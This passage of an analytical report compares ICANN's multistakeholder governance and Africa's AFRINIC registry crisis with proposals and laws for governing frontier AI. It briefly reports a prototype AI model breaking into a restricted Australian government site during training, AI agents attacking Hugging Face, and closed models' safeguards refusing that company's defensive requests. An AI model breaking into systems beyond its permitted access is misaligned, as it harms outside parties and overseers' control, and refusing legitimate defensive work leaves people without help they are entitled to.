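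| Russia | Welcomed the text but rejected paragraphs on "information integrity" and a digital role for the UN human rights office |
| India | Supported a multistakeholder Forum but wanted states to have the primary role in global decisions |
| Saudi Arabia | Stressed national sovereignty and governments' responsibility for international public policy |
| Iran | Said that the Forum was replacing cooperation among governments instead of complementing it |

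Iran was referring to "enhanced cooperation", a promise in the 2005 Tunis text that governments would work together as equals on international internet policy. States have never agreed how to carry it out, and a UN working group ended in 2018 without agreed recommendations. The resolution recalls that group's work and sets up nothing new. It includes a request for the Forum to work on a dialogue among governments, but "with the participation of all stakeholders", which is weaker than the intergovernmental segment the Group of 77 and China wanted.

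States that wanted more power therefore gained little, but they didn't give up their claims. The RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, describes the resolution as supporting a "multilateral approach", meaning one led by governments, which is hard to reconcile with the text. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) more accurately says that the resolution reaffirms principles without trying to settle every dispute. The resolution gives ICANN useful political support until the next review in 2035, but no legal protection. The United States and Iran, which agreed on little else, both said that it created no new legal obligations.

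### How litigation disabled Africa's address registry

Like ICANN, each of the five regional internet registries is a private body that must obey the law of the country where it is based. AFRINIC, which serves Africa and the Indian Ocean, is a company in Mauritius. From 2013 it allocated 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company belonging to Lu Heng, who also criticises attendance at ICANN's meetings. IPv4 addresses are the older kind, and they are scarce enough for holders to rent them out.

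In 2021 AFRINIC tried to take the addresses back, alleging that Cloud Innovation had broken its contract. CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa's 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses*, an essay critical of the company, cites an analysis by ARIN, the North American registry, that found most of the addresses were in use outside Africa. Cloud Innovation disputes AFRINIC's account. The company obtained a court order that stopped AFRINIC from reclaiming the addresses, and a motion in the litigation led to a freeze on AFRINIC's bank accounts.

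More lawsuits followed. By 2022 AFRINIC had no chief executive and too few directors to make decisions, and in September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed a receiver to keep it running and organise elections. At the first attempt, in June 2025, the election committee suspended voting after allegations that people had cast proxy votes without members' knowledge, and later annulled the result, according to Head Topics' *ICANN Joins Legal Action to Protect AFRINIC's Role*. ICANN warned the receiver that it might review whether AFRINIC was meeting its obligations.

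Cloud Innovation then petitioned the court to wind up AFRINIC and appoint a liquidator of the company's choice, arguing that only liquidation could protect the networks that depended on the registry. CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived* reports that the court allowed ICANN to join the case in May 2026. ICANN wanted the judges to understand that the addresses are not AFRINIC's property, so a liquidator can't distribute them like a bankrupt company's assets. In a separate interim order that month, the court barred Cloud Innovation from claiming that its leasing of addresses had judicial approval.

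ICANN, which coordinates the whole address system, thus had to ask a national court for permission to speak about one part of it, and it hasn't won the case. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* reports that the court reinstated the petition over the objections of ICANN and AFRINIC, after Cloud Innovation's lawyer explained an earlier absence. An unnamed judge told the author to expect a hearing in February 2027, but no published order confirms the date.

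Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC also disagree about who is a member of AFRINIC under company law. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, relies heavily on Cloud Innovation's documents but also gives AFRINIC's reply. On 11 June 2025, a court ordered AFRINIC to add Cloud Innovation to its register of members. Eight days later, in an oral ruling, the court described the company as simply a "resource member", which AFRINIC takes to mean a customer without a member's rights under company law. Cloud Innovation appeared on the official register on 9 October 2026, and on 29 October the receiver demanded its removal. The entry matters because registered members may be able to vote and appoint directors.

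AFRINIC's experience suggests that ICANN's negotiators were sensible in 2015 to drop their plan to make its participants legal members.

AFRINIC has partly recovered. It elected a new board in September 2025, and AFRINIC (2026) announced a meeting in Cape Town on 18 November to discuss six draft policies. But the receiver was still acting for it that autumn, more than three years after the court first appointed one.

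The courts share the blame with AFRINIC, which had a history of internal corruption. They also had good reason to scrutinize the registry, because withdrawing a company's addresses can take that company's customers offline. But freezing the registry's accounts endangered a service that thousands of other networks used. ICANN is less exposed because it has more money and no statutory members, but it too depends on judges understanding that it isn't an ordinary company.

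### New rules for recognising and removing registries

When AFRINIC's crisis began, the global rules had no procedure for removing a regional registry. Internet Coordination Policy 2 (ICP-2), which dates from 2001, covers only how to establish one. In November 2023 the heads of the five registries asked the ASO's Address Council, an elected body that handles global address policy, to revise ICP-2.

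The NRO's *Process for the review of ICP-2 and Timeline* records two rounds of public consultation in 2025 and the delivery of a recommended draft on 28 July 2026. The draft, the ASO AC's *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries*, covers every stage of a registry's existence.

ICANN could recognise a new registry only with the support of at least two-thirds of the existing registries that submit assessments. If all five submitted one, four would have to support the candidate. ICANN could disregard an objection from a registry that stood to lose territory or revenue, after giving it a chance to respond. It could also reject a candidate that the registries supported.

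Removing a registry, or "derecognition", would need the support of two-thirds of the other registries (three of the remaining four) and ICANN's approval. NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps* describes rehabilitation as the preferred course, with audits every five years to find problems earlier. In an emergency, ICANN and two-thirds of the registries could arrange for another operator to provide a failing registry's services for up to 90 days.

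A registry's own members could also propose its removal if a quarter of them agreed. Some people thought this threshold was too high, but the council kept it in May 2026 because it wanted removal to be a last resort. NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Status Report Q2 2026* (2026) adds that a petition somewhat short of the threshold could still give ICANN or the other registries grounds to act.

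The high thresholds would make it harder for a single litigant to cripple a registry and then use its weakness to have it replaced, but they would also slow the removal of a registry that had failed. Ninety days is short compared with a dispute that has lasted since 2021. The new rules would determine which registry ICANN and the other registries recognise, but they couldn't override a national court, such as one in Mauritius, that ordered a registry to keep its records or barred it from cooperating with a successor.

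They are also not in force yet. The timetable set adoption for the last quarter of 2026, but in September the registries' executive council still had to finish the text and agree with ICANN on how to approve it.

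## Proposals to govern frontier AI through private or multistakeholder bodies

In early 2026, two people who know ICANN well argued in public about its lessons for governing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), though neither wanted to copy ICANN.

Charles Mok, a Stanford research scholar who sits on ICANN's Nominating Committee, argues in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that ICANN grew out of unusually favourable conditions. The US government wanted to hand the work over, and engineers had spent years debating how to run it. Domain names also have to be unique, which justified a single coordinator and let it collect a fee on each name. AI has no equivalent, because hardly anyone wants "one world, one AI". Most governments would like several competing systems, preferably including one that works in their own language. Mok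 would keep only ICANN's bottom-up decision-making and power sharing, which he finds missing from AI governance today.

Sophia Bekele, who led the challenge over .africa, replied on CircleID that ICANN's arbitration record should make people wary. Besides her own case, she cited .persiangulf, which arbitrators dismissed in January 2026 because the company that brought the case had ceased to exist in 2018. Nobody had noticed, and the panel's fees had passed $274,000. That reflects at least as badly on the claimant as on ICANN. She wants any AI body to have a tribunal that can examine staff misconduct as well as board decisions, and developing countries to help write its rules.

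Bekele thought Mok was recommending ICANN as a model. Mok answered that his view was a plain "no", and Bekele quoted a 2024 post, which she attributes to him, that called ICANN a "potential model". He may have changed his mind, but by March 2026 they agreed on the main point. They still disagreed about who speaks for the public. Bekele saw promise in the New Delhi Declaration on AI, which had 88 signatories by her count, while Mok thought governments had written it with too little input from civil society.

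Milton Mueller, who campaigned for ICANN's independence, is more sympathetic to it than either of them. He told Hendrix in 2025 that AI poses much the same problem that ICANN was meant to solve, because the technology crosses borders and states are too hostile to one another to regulate it together. But he doubted that purely private, multistakeholder bodies could impose hard rules, and admitted he didn't know what would work. His doubt is worth taking seriously because he would have liked ICANN to be the answer.

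### An academic case for ICANN

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives the most favourable account. It draws on eight principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom identified in durable fisheries, forests and irrigation systems managed by their users. Harré finds several of these principles in ICANN: groups with defined roles, policy-making by those affected, open meetings with regular reviews, and sanctions that escalate from community pressure to the removal of directors. He concludes that the same principles could guide institutions for AI, preferably with several overlapping centres of authority so that no one can capture them all.

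Harré's discussion of ICANN is short and describes its rules more than their use. In practice, ICANN has suspended the duty to start its main reviews, and the Empowered Community has never removed a director. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because the sanctions he describes at ICANN fall on the Board, while those in his other example, Maine's lobster fishery, fall on people who use the resource. Someone who sets traps in another harbour's waters gets a warning, then loses gear, and may finally lose access. ICANN's notices of breach to registrars would have been a closer match.

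### A body for catastrophic risks only

Bayer's 2025 paper *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* compares ICANN with the engineers' association IEEE, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Trade Organization. She concludes that bodies able to act quickly tend to lack the power to compel compliance, while those with that power tend to be slow and political. She proposes a hybrid body that the European Union would launch.

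The new organisation would deal only with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It would leave out privacy, bias and competition, because states are unlikely to agree on them. States, companies, researchers and civil society would have equal representation. States could veto the founding standards but not their enforcement. Companies would help regulate access to models but couldn't decide alone what counts as a risk. Bayer also wants rotating seats, rights of appeal and public comment periods, which should make capture harder. She doesn't propose a source of funds.

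Enforcement would depend on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends requests to a model running on its developer's computers. The organisation would license the APIs of high-risk models. A provider that broke the rules could lose its place on the register, lose its access keys and be named on a public list. Bayer also proposes that ICANN create a top-level domain, .aiapi, for licensed APIs.

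The .aiapi domain would do little by itself, because a provider expelled from it could offer the same model from a .com address the same day, unless customers or governments insisted on the licence. Developers issue the access keys, so withdrawing them would require the developers' cooperation. Bayer acknowledges that unregistered APIs, copies and private systems would escape the scheme. Models that anyone can download would also escape it, a point Mueller made about DeepSeek, a Chinese model that spread because people were free to copy it.

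Two widely cited papers on international AI institutions drew instead on bodies made up of states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager et al., 2023) included the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) among its models for a regulator. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel et al., 2023) also drew on ICAO, and proposed a body that would certify countries' regulation of AI rather than certify companies.

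Some in the industry also favor aviation regulation as a model for AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a June 2026 essay that AI regulation should resemble the US Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test the largest models for four kinds of risk, and the government could block a release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the essay at length in its analysis of a bill that originally took a very different approach.

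### How SB 813 changed

As it stood in March 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Each organisation would write its own plan for auditing developers. The attorney general could accept or refuse a plan but not modify it. Certification would be voluntary, but developers would be almost immune from lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by a certified product, unless the harm was intentional.

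Despite their name, these organisations were supposed to be independent of the AI industry. ICANN gives registries and registrars seats and votes, but the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet complained that the bill shut companies out.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sharply criticised the bill's design, arguing that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards and that each would audit its own independence. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations could qualify. In the committee's example, a company notices safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but sends them out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian, whose family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

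The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to weaken the legal protection. By January 2026 the bill included a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The Chamber of Commerce objected that summer that a seven-member commission could not know enough about every use of AI, and the final law has no commission.

| Version | Who sets the standards | What passing an assessment does in court |
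|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Each private certifier, in its own plan | Defeats most claims for injury or damage |
| April 2025 amendments | Each certifier, within baseline rules from the attorney general | Creates a presumption of due care, which evidence can overturn |
| June 2026 | A seven-member state commission | No special protection |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Private assessors propose methods, and a state agency sets criteria for choosing assessors | Counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case |

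Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for "independent verification organizations". It must also write procedures for suspending or removing them. The organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, so long as the amount doesn't depend on the result.

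The agency has to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This roughly reverses ICANN's structure, with industry and civil society advising a government body.

The Office of Senator McNerney describes the law as establishing independent evaluations of AI. The law creates a way to recognise evaluators but expressly does not require developers to use them. Now that the legal shield has been removed, a developer's main reasons to use an evaluator are its reputation and some help in court.

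### Registering auditors and requiring audits

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same state agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before selling or conducting covered audits in the state, and the public will be able to report misconduct. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general.

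Auditors will pay annual fees. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year.

The conflict-of-interest rule became weaker before enactment. An earlier text barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. ICANN's 12-month rule for directors, though narrow, is stricter on this point.

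It is also unclear how much work registered auditors will have. As of July 2026, California had enacted no bill requiring independent audits of AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, included such a requirement, but it was removed before the bill passed. Trade groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked settled standards and enough people to do the work.

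Illinois went further with SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026. The governor signalled that he would sign it, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. The bill covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has complied.

The auditor has access to whatever it reasonably needs, and must report material failures and assess the company's internal controls. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company complies with a framework the company wrote itself, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. The bill also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, which hardly exist yet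 if the trade groups are right.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would close part of that gap. A Republican and a Democrat in Congress released it in June 2026. A federal centre would license verification organisations and set their standards of practice, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The verifiers would judge whether a company's framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it.

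### Promises by the companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

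Anthropic had already made a more specific promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI.

Anthropic's proposal for legislation that June suggests what it considers a good evaluator, although the September pledge may not follow the same terms. Evaluators would see a developer's unredacted risk reports and its most capable models. They would publish a review of its risk report, including any disagreement with its conclusions, and the developer generally couldn't stop them from voicing concerns. They would have no financial interest in the developer, and government or pooled funding would keep them independent of any one company.

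Those terms would make an evaluator hard to silence if a law imposed them. Under a voluntary pledge, the developer can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, subject to any contract it has signed, and the main deterrent is embarrassment.

The table sets these arrangements beside ICANN. None of them includes anything like ICANN's consensus policies, which companies agree in advance to obey.

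| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who may refuse them | What the state can do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | The GNSO for policy; ICANN and the companies for contracts | Nobody who wants to run or sell generic domains, though registries and registrars can jointly block new policies | Advise ICANN, and pass laws at home | Mostly registries and registrars |
| California SB 813 | Assessors propose methods; a state agency sets criteria for assessors | Any developer | Designate, suspend or remove assessors | The developer may pay its assessor |
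| California AB 1405 | The legislature and a state agency | No one who sells covered audits | Remove auditors from the register and refer them for enforcement | Auditors, through fees |
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature sets the duties; each developer writes its own framework | Only developers below the revenue threshold | Read the full audit reports | The developer hires the auditor |
| White House accord | The White House and the companies | Any company | Appoint an overseer, without legal power to enforce the accord | Presumably the companies |
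| Embedded evaluators | Each developer, with its evaluators | Any developer | Nothing under the pledges themselves | Presumably the developers |

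## Whether ICANN's design could work for frontier AI

ICANN can bind registries and registrars because they need an entry in a list that nearly every computer uses. A body for frontier AI could copy ICANN's working groups, votes and appeals, but it couldn't bind unwilling developers until it controlled something they can't do without.

### What could take the place of the root

An AI developer can train a model, offer it on an ordinary website and find customers without asking permission from any central body. The table lists other things a governing body might withhold.

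| Control point | Who controls it | What a developer could lose | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and a few allies, through export rules | Hardware for training and running models | Chips made elsewhere, or rented ones |
| Cloud computing | Data-centre owners and their governments | Rented computing capacity | Private data centres, or providers abroad |
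| Market licence | Each government, in its own territory | Legal sales there | Other markets, or models that users download |
| Government purchasing | Public agencies | Public contracts | Selling only to private customers |
| Insurance or liability protection | Legislatures, courts and insurers | Cover, or a defence in court | Going without, or operating where victims can't sue |

Chips most resemble the root, because few countries can supply them. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues noted that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restricted sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and suggested that access to computing could be a reward for states that join an international regime.

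These restrictions have had some effect. Chinese developers had been renting computers elsewhere in Asia, and the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has postponed releases as a result, but also that DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. A country with good enough chips of its own escapes American control, whereas setting up its own root would cut it off from names that everyone else can reach. Control over chips is therefore likely to weaken the more governments use it.

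Cloud providers could refuse to train or host uncertified models. Some of them, including Google and Alibaba, also develop models, so they would be policing their competitors.

Market licences look more practical. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in July 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of deploying a model in the United States. Australia announced in November that it would impose safety duties on every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the country has yet to publish a bill or say which companies it means.

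Few large developers would give up American customers to avoid a test, but smaller countries have less leverage. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could act together by refusing AI from countries that an international body hasn't certified, much as they refuse flights from countries that the aviation agency ICAO hasn't certified. In *Who Checks the Models?*, Accascina would rely on government purchasing, with a United Nations evaluation system modelled on the World Health Organization's vetting of medicines for international buyers.

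Liability protection is weaker because a developer can decline it. California's legislature also removed most of it from SB 813. Insurance would bind developers only if a law required them to carry it or if they feared large court judgments.

A private body doesn't control any of these things unless a government or a cloud company lends it the power. That is a problem for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with rivals, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). FINRA gets its power to police American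 brokers from a federal law that obliges most of them to join, but the AI companies have no such law behind them.

### What open-weight models do to a licence

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. A licence for frontier models is worth less if a similar model soon becomes available this way.

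Estimates of the delay vary with the method. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, 93 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware reports that the general gap could grow to nine months if American companies make it harder to train new models on their models' outputs.

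A licensing body would therefore control a new level of capability for about three to nine months. Software companies could still use that time to fix the weaknesses a new model can find. But ICANN's control of the root doesn't expire, because a registry that loses its entry can't keep its domain working for the general public. A downloaded model doesn't depend on a central list in this way.

Very large models are a partial exception. Kimi K3, an earlier version, was too big to run on an ordinary computer, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Most users of such a model need a data centre, and a government can regulate data centres within its borders. This advantage shrinks with time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.

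Banning open-weight models would close the gap in the licence, but it would also harm companies that rely on them. The White House hinted in July 2026 at banning American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open models. @IT gives one reason for their concern. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

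The planned standards authority may leave out some relevant developers. According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), Meta and many open-model developers would probably not face its first evaluations, though they could if their models reached its thresholds. Some people in the industry also fear that the authority could keep open-model developers out of standard-setting.

### Coordination and racing

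ICANN also benefits from the incentives of the people who use the root. Suppose two large network operators must each choose a list of top-level domains. Operator A prefers ICANN's list and operator B prefers a rival's, but both lose customers if their users can't reach the same names. The table uses invented figures to show each operator's gain, with A's first and B's second.

| | B uses ICANN's root | B uses the rival root |
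|---|---|---|
| **A uses ICANN's root** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses the rival root** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

If B expects A to use ICANN's root, B gains 3 by using it too and only 1 by leaving, so B has reason to stay even if nobody would punish it for leaving. Economists call this a coordination game. The rival root would be just as stable if everyone already used it, so ICANN's position is due in large part to having come first. The same incentive explains how governments could resent American control of the root for years and keep using it.

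Suppose two AI developers must each decide whether to follow a burdensome safety rule, such as delaying a release for tests. Each would prefer that both follow the rule than that neither does, but each gains most by skipping it while the other follows it.

| | B follows the rule | B skips the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the rule** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips the rule** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains one point by skipping the rule, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip it and end up with 2 points each, although they would have had 3 each if both had followed it. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone doesn't change it, but a penalty does if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than 1. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the penalty must be more than 4 points.

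The penalty must also cover both developers. If it applies only to A, A follows the rule and gets 1 while B skips it and gets 4, so A has reason to oppose the rule even though it would accept one that bound them both. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made a similar argument about China. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* as writing that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have". When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. A rule that depends on the US feeling safely ahead may therefore never start.

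The table leaves out some reasons developers might comply. They face the same competitors repeatedly, so each may comply now to keep the others complying later. Some might willingly follow a rule if they were sure others would, in which case outside evaluators who verify compliance might be enough. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break public promises, such as those in the White House accord.

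Repeated dealings restrain a company only if others can see it cheat and if it can't secure a decisive advantage in any one of them. A developer that expects its models to speed up its own research may think an early lead is decisive. The graduated sanctions that Harré recommends would be less effective against such a developer. A warning for a first offence deters a registrar that makes a little money from each bad customer, but not a developer that can win the market with one violation.

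ICANN faces a smaller version of the same dilemma over phishing. Checking customers costs a registrar money, so a registrar that skips the checks can undercut the others. ICANN can end that registrar's contract, as it did with Trustname. It can enforce rules that companies would rather avoid because the root is a coordination game, in which everyone benefits from using the same list. Frontier AI companies face similar competitive pressure, but they have no shared list that would give a regulator this leverage.

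### Mission and missing seats

Even ICANN's limited mission may be too broad. Cohen complained on an ICANN mailing list that ICANN combines technical work with public-interest policy without representing the public. His main example was the price Verisign charges for .com names.

A frontier AI body would have more trouble than ICANN limiting its mission. Hassabis's plan covers dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that the public wouldn't trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Adding those issues might win more public trust but would also give states and companies more to disagree about. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes this as a choice between breadth and depth, because strict commitments tend to deter the states whose participation matters most.

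Even a narrow mission for a frontier AI body would need constant revision, because the frontier moves quickly. Ho and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. By contrast, the definition of a top-level domain has hardly changed since 1987.

People outside the industry also have more at stake. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model broke into a restricted section of an Australian government health statistics site during training. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI told the government in September by writing to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Australia wasn't party to the training run and had no seat in any body that oversaw it. The government responded by planning compulsory incident reports and its own regulator.

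Phishing victims have no vote at ICANN either, but phishing requires a criminal to choose to misuse a domain name, whereas the Australian break-in happened while the developer was still building its product. It is impossible to give every possible victim a seat, so a law that victims' governments can enforce would protect them better. Charles Mok writes in CircleID that ICANN at least included civil society from the beginning, while AI governance is starting with heavy corporate influence.

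### Secrets and mistakes

ICANN can work in the open because the root zone is public and its list of name servers can't be used as a weapon. An AI evaluator may discover something dangerous to publish, such as a model's ability to break into power stations. The Council on Foreign Relations article, co-written by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, notes that no FINRA examination has produced a national security asset. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be a major target for spies. Open meetings and public comments could still shape its procedures, but few of its findings. Governments are unlikely to accept only an advisory role in decisions about such information.

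Commercial secrecy causes a similar problem. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent more than two months studying Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to censor confidential material, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful to its conclusions. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. That reason may be sound, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement in a way that readers of ICANN's monthly audit reports don't have to.

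Mistakes with frontier AI are also harder to reverse. If IANA entered the wrong server for a top-level domain, it could correct the root, and the correction would reach nearly everyone within two days. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

ICANN's appeals therefore suit only some AI decisions. If a body wrongly refused to certify a model, arbitrators could later send the decision back, though the developer would have lost time and money, as the applicants for .web did. But a ruling two years after the body wrongly approved the release of dangerous weights would be useless, so objections would need to be answered before the release.

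### How fast each side moves

METR publishes a widely used measure of AI progress, based on how long a person would need for the tasks that models can complete. In its original chart, that length doubled about every four months. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The table converts ICANN's times into doublings at the four-month rate.

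| ICANN process | Time taken | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the governments' Kigali advice | 4 months | 1 |
| DNS abuse amendments, from draft to force | 10 months | 2.5 |
| Associated domain checks, to initial report | 12 months | 3 |
| First .web arbitration | 30 months | 7.5 |
| Registration data policy | 87 months | Nearly 22 |

Three doublings turn a one-hour task into an eight-hour one. A working group that starts by studying a model that can do an afternoon's work might publish its first draft when models can do several days' work. No trend is likely to hold for 22 doublings, so the last row is not a forecast.

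Progress at the leading companies may even be accelerating. METR studied Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research.

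There is good evidence on the other side. METR's November update also tested judgement, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do at work. He cites internal OpenAI data, in which the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied.

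Naam's point weakens predictions about automated research more than it reassures regulators. Software can check whether an attempt to break into a computer has succeeded, and models have improved fastest on tasks that can be checked this way. Even if the true doubling time were eight months, the registration data policy would still have spanned nearly 11 doublings.

A treaty would probably be no faster than ICANN. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* describes a UN group on cybersecurity that first met in 2004 and did not produce its 11 voluntary norms until 2015.

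A better approach is to separate individual decisions from rule-making, as ICANN does. IANA's staff process routine changes to the root zone while policy groups spend years debating the rules. The 30-day review in Hassabis's plan would last only a quarter of a doubling period. Reviewers would still need new tests, because old ones soon become too easy for the models.

### The case for the model, and the American contract

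The best argument for ICANN's model is that the people who understand frontier systems mostly work for the companies that build them. A regulator that wrote detailed technical rules without them would make mistakes, and its rules would soon be out of date. ICANN brings industry experts into rule-making alongside their critics, and gives the critics votes.

The model also doesn't need a treaty, and one looks unlikely. Finland and Norway led a call in September 2026 for stronger controls on frontier AI, but neither the United States nor China signed it. China has set up its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, with 29 founding members, while the United States rejects any global control scheme, according to The Indian Express' *Don’t wait for consensus on AI governance*.

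Rival governments can share technical standards. Russia, Iran and the United States all use the same DNS root, and ICANN kept .ru in it after Russia invaded Ukraine. An AI body that defined common tests might also be useful to governments that would not accept each other's inspectors.

But ICANN gained its position with government backing. It spent its first 18 years under agreements with the United States, which was also home to most of the early internet industry. The American contract gave ICANN time to become hard to replace. By the time the US government gave up its oversight role in 2016, ICANN had a steady income, contracts with the industry and a root that everyone already used.

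No government has taken that role in AI. The White House accord names no agency to supervise it, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. 李 reports that the White House considered a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected in public. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the positions of five large developers and found a variety of proposals without clear rules, so the companies' requests don't settle the matter.

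Washington could still give a private AI body the kind of backing it once gave ICANN, most simply by making membership a condition of selling in the United States. Other countries would have more reason to object than they did in 1998. China has capable models of its own, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, even American allies are likely to hesitate before accepting a body that American companies fund. A promise to hand over control later might not persuade them, since ICANN's handover came 16 years late.

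The ICANN model therefore looks plausible for writing technical standards, but not as the only restraint on an AI race. Evan Leibovitch, a frequent critic of ICANN, prefers aviation's arrangement. In the message Cohen was replying to, he described two bodies that keep each other in check, ICAO for states and the International Air Transport Association for airlines. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* also recommends aviation as a model, because planes, like AI, are part of daily life around the world. Aviation is the better model here because states can close their airspace to those who ignore the rules.

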